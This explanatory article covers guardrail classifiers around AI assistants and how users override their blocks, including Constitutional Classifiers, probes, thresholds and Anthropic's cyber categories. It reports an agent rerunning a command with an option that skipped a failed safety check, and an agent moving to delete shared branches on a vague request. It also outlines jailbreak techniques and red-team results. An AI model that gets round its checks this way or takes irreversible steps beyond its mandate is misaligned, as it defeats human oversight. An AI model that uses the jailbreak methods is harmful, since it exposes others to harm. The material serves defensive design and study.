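# Separate guardrail layers in AI assistants and user override of their blocks

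## What a separate guardrail layer is and what it means to override it

An AI assistant is built around a large language model, the main model, which answers the user's questions or carries out tasks. Many providers also run a guardrail layer, which is separate software that checks what the user sends, what the main model writes and, if the assistant can act on a computer, what it is about to do. A classifier, a model that sorts content into categories such as allowed and blocked, does most of the checking. A block occurs when the layer stops a request, an answer or an action. An override is an authorised way for a user, a developer or an administrator to go ahead despite a block.

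Providers also train the main model itself to refuse harmful requests. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) point out in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* that this training makes harmful answers less likely but doesn't guarantee that any single answer is safe. Providers can update or replace a filter outside the model without retraining the main model. But the filter can miss subtle harms that fall outside the limited set of categories and labelled examples its makers give it.

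### The path of a request

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) explains its classifier with the example of a user who asks an assistant how to buy a tiger in America. The input check does not flag the question, so it goes to the main model, which tells the user to go to the zoo and steal one. The output check then classifies that answer as criminal planning, so the user never sees it. In the arrangement that *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes, the layer replaces the answer with a stock sentence such as "Sorry, I cannot assist with that".

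Only an output check would have caught the theft tip, but by then the provider would already have paid for the answer. Blocking a request before the model answers saves that cost, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*. Some products check only the input or only the output.

"Input" covers more than the words the user typed. For Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, two of Anthropic's 2026 models, the classifiers also check files, web search results, stored memory and content from connected services, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. A sentence in a document that someone else wrote can therefore trigger a block. A block on the output can come before the answer starts or partway through it, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to treat an answer that was cut off as incomplete.

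An agent, meaning an assistant that runs commands and uses other software on the user's behalf, needs a further check. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user to approve each command by default. In its "auto mode", a classifier approves commands instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the company's incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a program that developers keep). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, worked out which names matched, and issued a command to delete them. Auto mode would block that command before it ran, because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A filter for harmful text would probably have missed this, because the request was innocent and the problem was the action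 the agent took.

Three details of that check matter for overrides:

- Most actions never reach the classifier. Reading files and editing code inside the project folder go straight through.
- The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations of them. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision.
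- A block does not end the session. The agent gets the denial back with a reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user, as Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains.

Some checks assess a conversation without blocking anything, so the user has nothing to override. For example, since June 2026 Anthropic has had Claude write a short assessment of a conversation right after responding, and flagged conversations go to offline review, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*.

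### A block and a refusal

In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code for easy security improvements to a product he was working on. The agent found a flaw with a one-line fix, and he agreed to it. Then the safeguards stopped the work. This counts as a block because, by his account, the main model had not refused and had already done half the job.

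A refusal is the main model's own decision and requires no other software. For example, when a user asks for instructions for making a weapon, the main model briefly declines and suggests something safer. A classifier can still flag the refusal because it discusses the harmful subject, as OpenAI warns developers who use its moderation models.

Users can hardly tell a classifier block from a model refusal on the screen, and providers' terminology adds to the confusion. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) states that the two are distinct. Yet Anthropic's programming interface returns both under the label "refusal", and the company's current documentation also calls the classifier's action a refusal. A second field usually identifies a classifier block by giving the classifier's category, such as "cyber" or "bio", but this field can be empty.

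A user can explain the circumstances to a main model that has refused a request, and it may then agree to help. After a guardrail block, resending the request to the same model usually triggers another block, because the flagged content is still in the conversation. An override applies only to the guardrail layer, so the main model may still refuse to help a security tester whom the provider has exempted from the cyber classifier.

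The company that makes a product may be unable to override a block that appears in it. Cursor is a code editor that offers models from several providers. When users saw the message "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy", a reply in the forum thread *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy"* explained that Cursor only passes the message on and cannot influence the filter.

With many of Anthropic's blocks, a less capable model answers the blocked request, and a label shows the user which model it was. This can feel like an override because the user gets an answer, but the stronger model is still blocked from giving one.

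### Errors, scores and thresholds

A false positive is a legitimate request, answer or action that the layer blocks. The engineer's one-line fix was a false positive, if his account is right. Owners of household electronics have complained of similar trouble. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* quotes Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, who called his company's blocks on people taking devices apart largely accidental. A false negative is something harmful that the layer lets through.

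The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the layer blocks, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful items that it misses. When Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees, the complete system blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. The system also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. That is only about nine misses, so the second rate is a rough estimate.

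A guardrail with a low false positive rate can still wrongly block many people, because harmful content is rare. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found self-harm in 0.04% of the prompts they sampled at OpenAI. At that rate, a million prompts would include 400 involving self-harm. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of the others would flag nearly 10,000 harmless prompts, about 25 for every real case.

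A guardrail normally bases each decision on a score. OpenAI's moderation models give each category a score from 0 to 1, indicating the model's confidence that the content belongs in that category. Llama Guard outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and its score is the probability it assigns to that first word. The guardrail blocks content that scores above a threshold somebody has chosen. If a picture scores 0.85 for violence, a threshold of 0.8 blocks it and a threshold of 0.9 lets it pass. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful content but also blocks more innocent content.

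The score does not measure intent or how much damage the content would do. OpenAI gives the example of a frame from a war film, which scores above 0.8 for violence. The picture does show violence, so the classifier is right, but a film student would have good reason to complain if it were blocked. Markov and colleagues make the same point about the sentence "I will kill you", which their rules label as violence but which would be acceptable in a novel. The classifier can therefore be correct about the category while the block is a false positive. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block.

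### History: where guard models came from

On 10 August 2022, OpenAI opened its Moderation endpoint, a free service that checks text for developers. *New and improved content moderation tooling* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a service that looked for sexual, hateful and violent content and the promotion of self-harm, and covered only text generated by OpenAI's own models. In December 2023, researchers at Meta released Llama Guard with its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone could run and adapt it. Developers could rewrite its list of forbidden categories in plain language. The model also judged the user's words and the assistant's words as separate tasks, which the researchers said no available moderation tool did. Both tools were optional for developers, whereas Anthropic runs its checks on every request to Claude Fable 5, released in June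 2026.

### Three kinds of override

Someone can override a guardrail by changing a setting. By default, Claude Code's classifier trusts only the code repository in which the user is working. It keeps blocking a company's uploads to its own storage because it has no information about who owns that storage. Anthropic provides settings where the company can list the repositories, storage and web domains it trusts, which stops the routine blocks. The company decides this once, in advance, and the decision covers every later action of that sort.

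A provider can grant an exemption in advance. A firm that breaks into its clients' networks at their request to find weak spots needs the kind of help that a cyber classifier is meant to block. It can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, and there is a similar programme for life sciences organisations. The provider examines the applicant and the purpose, then stops blocking requests of the approved kind. The engineer at ./techtipsy was furious that applicants to the cyber programme had to hand over an identity document and wait days, and might still be rejected.

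The user can also confirm an action at the moment of the block. In the example of the old branches, auto mode stops the deletion, the agent asks whether it should delete the branches on the shared server too, and the user says yes. The classifier reads the user's messages, so it can take this clear instruction into account when the agent tries again. This override covers one action, and the user is considering that specific action when they approve it.

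When a user appeals a block, the provider still makes the decision, and the user cannot proceed until the provider agrees. In a statement from its developer account, reposted under the title *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic pointed developers whose requests it had wrongly flagged to an appeal form, and users of its apps to a thumbs-down button. The button only sends feedback, which gives the user even less than an appeal does, because it may help the company adjust the classifier later but doesn't unblock the current request.

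A jailbreak uses prompts to get past safeguards without permission. Wang and colleagues list known methods, such as translating a harmful request into a language in which the model has had less safety training, like Zulu, or breaking it into harmless-looking pieces. For such an attack to work, both the guardrail layer and the main model have to fail. The output may be identical to what an exempt researcher would get, and the only difference is that the researcher has authorisation. Rewording a blocked request is harder to classify. Anthropic itself suggests that users edit a flagged message and try again, which helps the classifier judge the request if the user is clarifying what they want, but is jailbreaking if the user is trying to hide it.

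### The central problem

Providers build a guardrail layer because the main model may be wrong or the user may mean harm. Overriding a block lets the model or the user make the decision instead.

The main model is the easier of the two to stop from overriding the guardrail, though this takes deliberate work. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent's command failed a safety check, and the agent ran it again with the option that skips the check. Auto mode's standard rules therefore block an agent from changing its own permission settings. When auto mode starts, it also sets aside any permission broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code without the classifier checking it.

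Users are harder to handle because their instructions should sometimes determine what the layer allows. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed change to the code, and the classifier accepted this as permission to overwrite the project's history by force, which the user had never mentioned. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Even a real confirmation is weaker than it looks, because the user who gives it may have caused the problem with a vague request. The user also hears the agent's own explanation of why the action is fine, which Anthropic hides from the classifier.

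Without overrides, every request blocked by mistake would stay blocked. The engineer at ./techtipsy argues that this burden falls on defenders, since criminals can use models that have no safeguards. He is right about who bears the burden, but the blocks may still stop some criminals even though other tools exist.

Anthropic has tried to rule out the override for some actions. Auto mode's classifier should never approve sending a company's code or secrets to an outside address, whatever the user tells it. The user can still switch auto mode off or type the command by hand, because it is their computer and the check is there largely to protect them from the agent's mistakes. A block on help with malware is meant to protect other people from the user, so the user's assurance that everything is fine counts for much less.

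## Choosing what to check outside the main model and where

Training already gives the main model some version of most rules, so the designer of a guardrail layer has to decide which ones to enforce outside it as well. The designer must also decide whether to check the request, the answer or both together, and what kind of software should do the checking. These decisions determine how much information the layer has when it blocks something, and so how often users will have good reason to want an override.

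### Arguments for a separate layer

The most practical argument for a separate guard is that it is easier to maintain. Operators can update it without retraining the main model, and can calibrate and monitor it independently, according to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on an open guard model. Changing a guard affects only what gets blocked, but retraining the main model to refuse a new kind of request may also change how it answers unrelated questions, so the provider has to retest those too.

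A provider can also test a guard without the main model. Artificial Analysis gave 7,232 prompts to a range of guard models and counted their mistakes. Every guard's output amounted to "safe" or "unsafe", which is easy to score. Main models are harder to score because they often give something in between, such as a partial answer with a warning.

The third argument is that a persuasive user may talk the main model into something, because providers train it to follow the user's instructions. A guard receives the same words as material to classify. For its test, Artificial Analysis used gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that applies the operator's policy, and told it never to follow instructions inside the message it was judging. Such an instruction can fail, since most guards are language models themselves. Withholding text from the guard gives stronger protection. Anthropic, for example,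 keeps a coding agent's explanations away from the classifier that checks the agent's actions.

### Arguments against it

A guard that receives less text has less information to judge by. *Safe Responses Matter* (Li and Zhan, 2026) studied how models that take images as well as text respond to harmful requests. Sometimes the model refuses, sometimes it answers with a warning or a reference to the law, and sometimes it produces something harmful. A guard that reads only the request blocks all of these, although only the last needs blocking. When Li and Zhan added several such guards to LLaVA 1.6, an open model, it rejected many more harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

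The layer also adds delay and expense to every request, including the great majority that are harmless. Wang and colleagues measure the delay as the response time with the guardrail minus the response time without it, and they count the extra graphics memory separately. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that nearly all the guards tested slowed the robot's controlling model, and that the slowest made tasks take about 20 times as long.

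A legitimate request has to pass both the main model and the guard, so their errors can add up. If each wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate requests, and they block different ones, 2% are blocked in total. The provider accepts this because harmful requests also have to pass both.

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there can be language models whose harmful prompts or outputs no efficient external filter can reliably distinguish from innocent ones. They acknowledge that the models they construct for the proof behave in a contrived way, so the result rules out a guarantee that external filters will work for every model but doesn't predict how often a real filter will fail.

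### Which rules to move outside

A rule suits a separate layer when the guard can apply it from the text alone and missing a violation would be bad enough to justify some wrongful blocks. A rule against helping with chemical weapons fits both conditions well. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* draws the line between college chemistry homework, which Claude should help with, and the synthesis of "Schedule 1" chemicals, the most tightly controlled group. A user's stated purpose should not move that line much, because the guard cannot verify it and other people would bear the harm.

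The main model is better suited to applying rules that depend on the user's situation, because it can ask what the user is trying to do or give a partial answer, while a guard can usually only allow or block the text.

Broad categories are a poor choice for the outer layer. *HaloGuard 1.0* points out that a label such as "cyber" or "self-harm" isn't enough to decide whether to block a request, because the same subjects come up in defensive security, journalism and support for victims. An outer layer that blocks the whole category will block these uses too. It is usually better to enforce only the narrow, most dangerous part of a category there and leave the rest to the main model.

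The rule also determines whether the check should run on the input or the output. Rules about what the user is attempting should be checked on the input, and rules about what must not leave the system, such as someone's personal data, should be checked on the output. The output check is needed because the request may give no hint of the problem, as with the question about buying a tiger.

### Requests, answers and whole exchanges

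An input check examines only what goes into the main model. It can run while the main model is getting started, so the user may not notice any delay. But it has to predict what the main model will do, and a cautious prediction leads to the overblocking that Li and Zhan describe.

An output check reads what the main model wrote, which avoids blocking a dangerous question that the model has handled safely. But assistants normally display an answer as they write it, so the provider can either hold the text back until the check finishes, which delays the answer, or check it continuously and cut it off partway through if it becomes harmful. An output check that reads only the answer can also miss harm that depends on the question. For example, "Yes, twice that amount" could answer a question about a recipe or about poisoning someone.

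An exchange check reads the answer together with the request that led to it. It can detect harm that is apparent only when the two are read together, and can identify when an alarming phrase in the answer responds to an innocent question. It takes more compute because the classifier has to process the request as well as each new piece of the answer. It can still miss harm that builds up over many messages unless the designer gives it the whole session.

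A guard that reads more or checks later does not always produce fewer false positives. In the robot benchmark, Llama Guard wrongly flagged 18.39% of safe tasks when it checked at the planning stage, but only 2.68% at the earlier perception stage. For another guard, EMBGuard, adding the robot's camera image reduced planning-stage false positives from 26.76% to 18.12%. The benchmark's explanation is that the image diluted the signs of danger, which also let more attacks through. Designers therefore have to measure both false positives and missed attacks again after moving a check or giving it more to read.

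### Fixed rules, language models and probes

The simplest guard is a fixed rule, such as a list of forbidden words or patterns. It runs almost instantly, and anyone can see why it blocked something. But it ignores meaning, which is a serious weakness. *StepShield* (2026) tested guards on records of AI agents at work, about 8% of which contained rogue behaviour. A pattern-based guard caught 86% of the rogue cases but flagged 78% of the harmless ones. A language model used as a judge caught 95.4% of the rogue cases and flagged 5.6% of the harmless ones. At those rates, about 9% of the pattern guard's alerts were correct, compared with 60% of the language model's. Fixed rules still make sense when what is forbidden has an exact form, such as a folder that an agent must never open.

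A separate language model can classify text by its meaning and apply a policy written in plain language. Its usual weakness is relying on alarming words. *HaloGuard 1.0* addresses this in the training data. It divides its policy into 2,940 subcategories and, for each harmful one, adds generated harmless prompts on the same topic, in similar words but with a different intent. Keywords alone can't distinguish these prompts from harmful ones, so the model has to learn something about intent.

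These guards can be slow because most of them write out their verdict piece by piece, as a chatbot writes an answer. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that takes in the list of categories and the text together and scores all the categories in one pass. It has 0.3 billion parameters (weights), while the guards in the paper's comparison have 7 to 27 billion. In the paper's own tests, it responded up to 17 times faster.

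A probe is a small classifier that reads the main model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. Because the main model already computes these, the probe adds almost no computation. It can also detect signals that a classifier reading only the words would miss. But building a probe requires access to the model's internals, which a company renting a closed model over the internet doesn't have.

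How much the activations add is disputed. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compared probes with the main model's own refusals at the same false-alarm rate. The probes did no better across all the harmful prompts, but the results varied by type. On one kind of disguised request, refusals caught 4.7% and most probes caught more, up to 26% when they read the request itself. On another, refusals caught 64.8% and most probes reading the request itself caught between 30% and 62%. Probes may therefore be more useful alongside other checks than in place of them.

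### Constitutional Classifiers: the first version

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described a guardrail that Anthropic built mainly to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The guardrail was based on a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, permitted content included explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, while forbidden content included acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals.

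The researchers then used the constitution to produce training data:

1. A language model with no training to refuse wrote requests covering each category in the constitution, and then harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. The researchers varied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and adding known styles of jailbreak.
3. They had a model generate further attacks, and mixed in ordinary harmless text from contractors to keep false positives down.

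To cover a new threat, the researchers could edit the constitution, generate new data and retrain the classifiers, without retraining the main model. The permitted list also helped limit false positives by giving the classifiers examples of legitimate chemistry near the boundary.

One classifier read the input. Another read the output and, after each token (a word or part of a word), estimated the probability that the finished answer would be harmful. If the estimate exceeded a set threshold, the system stopped the answer there.

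Anthropic invited 405 people to red-team, or attack, an early prototype and offered up to $15,000. The researchers were most worried about a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every harmful question in a subject, because a weapon-maker without expertise would need reliable help at many steps. The researchers estimate that the testers spent over 3,000 hours. No tester got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, though some extracted harmful information.

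That prototype blocked far too many legitimate requests. A later version blocked over 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, while the main model alone blocked 14%. It raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased computing costs by 23.7%. In a later public contest against the first generation, one tester found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic.

The tests also exposed a bug outside the classifiers that let the system keep sending text for a short while after the output classifier had flagged it. Designers therefore have to test the blocking mechanism as well as the classifier's accuracy.

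### Constitutional Classifiers++

Further testing showed that attackers could exploit the separation between the two classifiers, because a request and an answer could each look acceptable alone. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It reads the request first, then checks the answer against that request in batches of tokens as the main model writes it.

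Testers found serious weaknesses in the exchange classifier at less than half the rate for the pair of classifiers it replaced. But it used 50% more compute, because a larger model now had to monitor every answer.

The researchers cut the compute required by using a cascade of two classifiers. The first uses little compute and screens every exchange, passing suspicious ones to a second that is more accurate but uses more compute. The first can produce many false positives, because the user sees no block unless the second also flags the exchange. However, attacks the first misses never reach the second, so the researchers set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of their known attacks.

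The average cost per exchange is:

*cost = first-stage cost + share escalated × second-stage cost*

In the first cascade, the first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second-stage classifier and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. If the second stage uses 1 unit per exchange, the cascade uses an average of 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units. The first stage accounts for about 77% of that, so the researchers needed to reduce its compute, since reducing the second stage's would barely help.

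#### The probe

They used a linear probe. For each token, it computes

*p = σ(W · a + b)*

where *a* is the list of the main model's activations, *W* is a list of learned weights, *b* is a learned constant, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The paper illustrates the saving with Gemma 3, Google's family of open models. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, whereas running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

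Such a probe is hard to train because the labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful answer may open with a harmless paragraph that could equally have opened a harmless answer. If training penalized low scores on that paragraph, the probe would learn to score such openings at about 50%. The researchers instead gave most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. Low scores on a harmless opening then add almost nothing to the training penalty, while a confident false alarm adds a lot, which is appropriate because one flag ends the whole answer. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word could not trigger a block. The probe performed worst when they left out both changes.

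On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe performed almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Combining the two worked better than either alone, because their mistakes overlapped less than those of two language-model classifiers. But the probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests, so in the final system it can escalate an exchange but not block it by itself. After an escalation, the system combines both scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the Haiku classifier at 0.45.

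#### Cost and refusals

The researchers ran this system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, in a "shadow" test that recorded its decisions alongside the live service. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. Because the probe uses almost no compute, the cascade needs roughly 5.5% of the compute required to run the second stage on everything. The second-stage classifier used about a third of the compute of the original exchange classifier, so the cascade should need about 2% of the original's compute. The paper reports a reduction of about 40-fold, to 2.5%, so the formula accounts for most of the saving.

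In the paper's comparison of the four designs below, a "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
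| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system refused 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000, so about 99% of what the probe escalated went through after the second check. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. But the researchers' own rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The probe made the system use much less compute, but the table doesn't show that it reduced refusals.

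The 0.05% is also a share of all queries, including any the system was right to flag, so it isn't a false positive rate. It averages over everyone who uses the model, most of whom presumably never ask about pathogens or toxic chemicals. A biologist could have far more than one in 2,000 queries blocked, particularly as the probe is more prone to flag harmless science.

#### What the testers achieved

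Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. None found a universal jailbreak that got answers to all eight target questions with half the detail an unguarded model gives. One tester found a high-risk vulnerability after 30 hours, which got substantial answers to at least six of the eight.

The paper presents the final system as its most robust, but its rate of discovered vulnerabilities, though the lowest, rests on a single finding. If the system had been exactly as weak as the earlier cascade, the same number of attempts would have found about 1.7 such vulnerabilities on average, so finding one is weak evidence of an improvement. The evidence that it is no worse than the cascade, at about an eighth of the cost, is more useful to a designer.

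The earlier cascade also shows the risk of relying on paid contests. Its contestants found no universal jailbreak either, but a footnote in the paper reports that expert testers outside the contest did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### How a probe ties the layer to the main model

A probe lacks some of the independence that justified a separate layer, because it depends on one model's activations. When the provider updates that model, the same text may produce different activations.

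Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested guardrail probes on 16 updates to public language models. They trained each probe on the old model, set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then ran the unchanged probe on the new model. In the first group of nine tests, the false positive rate at least doubled in eight. In a second group of nine, which used a different kind of update and a different prompt format, it at least doubled in two and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

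Developers often check a classifier by measuring how well it ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones. That check would have missed this, because the ranking barely changed in any of the tests. An update can raise all the scores together, which keeps them in the same order but pushes many harmless prompts over the fixed threshold. Users would then see more blocks even though nobody had changed the rules.

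To repair the probe after a model update, the provider runs a stored set of harmless prompts through the updated model and moves the threshold until the probe again flags 1% of them. In the first group of tests, this restored the intended rate every time without new labelling. The provider also needs to protect the stored prompts. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of them with harmful prompts chosen to distort the threshold, the reset probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

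A guard that reads only text avoids this problem, although an update to the main model can still change the text an output check has to assess. A provider that uses a probe has to recheck its threshold at every model update, and should do so before releasing the new version to users.

### Comparing open guard models

A company that lacks the means to build its own classifiers can choose among open guard models. Artificial Analysis compared many of them in partnership with NVIDIA, though it says it did the analysis independently. The models tested included NVIDIA's own Nemotron guards, Meta's Llama Guard, Qwen3Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian, Google's ShieldGemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard.

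Artificial Analysis measured the share of unsafe prompts each guard caught, the share of safe prompts it let through, and how long it took. One of the three test sets, XSTest, includes 250 safe prompts with words that often appear in dangerous requests. Some guards caught more of the unsafe prompts but also blocked more of the safe ones, and Artificial Analysis concluded that no single guard was best for every product.

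The comparison covers only prompts, so it doesn't show how well these models check answers. The timings also may not be directly comparable, because Artificial Analysis ran nearly all the guards on its own machines but could reach OpenAI's moderation service only over the internet.

Developers of guards publish more precise figures, usually from tests of their own products. Many report an F1 score, which combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of alerts that were correct. Zaratiana and colleagues found that their small model averaged 87.7 on prompts, just below WildGuard, which has 7 billion parameters and scored 88.0. The best competitor scored 89.4, while ShieldGemma, with 27 billion parameters, scored only 69.6, so size is a poor guide to quality. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports an average of 90.9 for its smaller version, with 4.3% false positives and 9.5% false negatives, but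 it used a different set of benchmarks, so the two results can't be used to rank the models.

Guards that detect harm about equally well can also differ widely in how often they flag harmless prompts. *Exstill* (2026) compared its developers' own guards with four public ones. One of its guards flagged 9.8% of harmless prompts written to sound harmful, while gpt-oss-safeguard and two versions of Qwen3Guard flagged between 17.8% and 29.2%. A Qwen3Guard model that detected harm about as well flagged more than twice as many of these prompts. The developers had an interest in that result, but a buyer can easily repeat the test, and false positives on difficult harmless prompts will probably matter more to users than a point or two of F1.

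General benchmarks also leave out the specialist requests that some businesses receive every day. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so the user is asking how to mislead people about that risk. A general guard may not flag the request. The researchers trained a guard on financial, medical and legal material and tested it on 2,275 examples labelled by experts in those fields. It beat WildGuard by up to 8.9% on prompts and 15.3% on answers, though the researchers designed the test themselves. A bank choosing a guard would learn more from testing it on a few hundred of its own customers' questions than from another general ranking.

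## Setting how strictly the classifier blocks

The classifier's blocking threshold largely determines how many legitimate users the guardrail layer stops, how many harmful requests it misses, and how many people will want to override a block.

### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical assistant receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the rest. It therefore makes 95 correct blocks and about 500 false ones (0.05% of 999,900), so roughly five in six blocks affect legitimate users.

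Most of the blocks are wrong despite the low false positive rate, because legitimate requests outnumber harmful ones by almost 10,000 to one. The general formula is

*share of blocks that are wrong = f(1 − h) / [f(1 − h) + c × h]*

where *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, *c* is the share of harmful requests the classifier catches, and *f* is its false positive rate.

The table below changes one part of the example at a time. All the figures are hypothetical.

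| Case | Harmful requests per million | Harmful caught | Harmful missed | Legitimate blocked | Share of blocks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 100 | 95 | 5 | 500 | 84% |
| Looser threshold | 100 | 80 | 20 | 100 | 56% |
| Stricter threshold | 100 | 99 | 1 | 5,000 | 98% |
| Harmful requests ten times rarer | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 500 | 98% |
| Harmful requests ten times more common | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 500 | 34% |
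| More precise classifier | 100 | 95 | 5 | 100 | 51% |

The share of requests that are harmful affects how often blocks are wrong as much as the classifier does. With the same classifier and threshold, between 34% and 98% of blocks are wrong, depending only on who uses the product. Test sets can therefore mislead. If half the prompts are harmful, the same classifier will look nearly perfect, with about one block in 1,900 wrong.

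The table also shows that as the threshold gets stricter, the classifier blocks more legitimate requests for each extra harmful one it catches. Moving from the looser threshold to the starting one catches 15 more harmful requests and blocks 400 more legitimate ones, or about 27 for each extra harmful request caught. Moving from the starting threshold to the stricter one catches only four more and blocks another 4,500, or 1,125 for each.

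Whether that is worth paying depends on how bad the two errors are. Let *M* be the cost of missing a harmful request and *B* the cost of blocking a legitimate one. If a request has probability *p* of being harmful, letting it through costs *p × M* on average and blocking it costs *(1 − p) × B*. Blocking is cheaper when

*p > B / (B + M)*

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful block, the provider should block anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful, even though it knows that nearly all the people it stops will be innocent. Nobody knows *M* precisely, and a classifier's score is rarely a true probability of harm, so the formula is more useful for explaining a provider's caution than for setting an exact threshold.

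### The safety margin

The safety margin is the band of probably harmless requests that a provider deliberately blocks in order to miss fewer harmful ones. Some harmful requests, especially those the user has disguised, score no higher than a programmer's ordinary question. To catch them, the provider has to set the threshold low enough to block the programmer's question too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that a request has to look very clearly safe to avoid triggering the classifier.

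Anthropic made this margin much larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and is offered only to selected partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two suggests what worried the company. In a test on the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 produced a complete working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) in 88.4% of 250 trials. Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, succeeded 8.8% of the time. *M* in the formula above had risen a great deal, so it made sense to block at a lower probability of harm.

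The system card says that Anthropic also wanted to launch the model sooner, so it put the classifiers' robustness and coverage first and left precision for later. Most users benefited because they got a better model earlier for work unrelated to hacking or biology. Security staff and biologists were more likely to have legitimate requests blocked, and how much this hurt them depended on how long the work on precision took.

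A wide margin also limits the harm from small jailbreaks. If a trick gets a request only slightly past the classifier, that request will usually be in the margin and was probably harmless anyway. Anthropic tested the safeguards with an automated attacker that could try again whenever the classifier blocked it. The attacker completed 57% of a set of short hacking tasks on Opus 4.8 and 5% on Fable 5. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the margin, because Fable 5's classifiers were also new and had a broader scope. Despite the stricter blocking, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, took only a few hours to find a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about offensive hacking.

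A borderline request may also be allowed one day and blocked the next. ALICE, one of the outside firms that attacked the safeguards, completed none of its assigned tasks but found that the classifiers treated marginal dual-use requests inconsistently.

### Four categories of cybersecurity use

A margin needs a rule to be a margin around. Anthropic published its rule for Fable 5 in early July 2026, in a post that sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

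| Category | Two examples | What the classifier should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware; hiding an attack from security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a network to test its defences; developing an exploit | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
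| Benign use | Debugging; analysing logs for signs of an attack | Allow, though the margin will catch some |

Some of the prohibited items are also useful to defenders, but Anthropic prohibits them because they help attackers far more or because the potential harm is very high. For example, debugging malware is prohibited, even though the closely related task of taking it apart to see how it works is considered benign.

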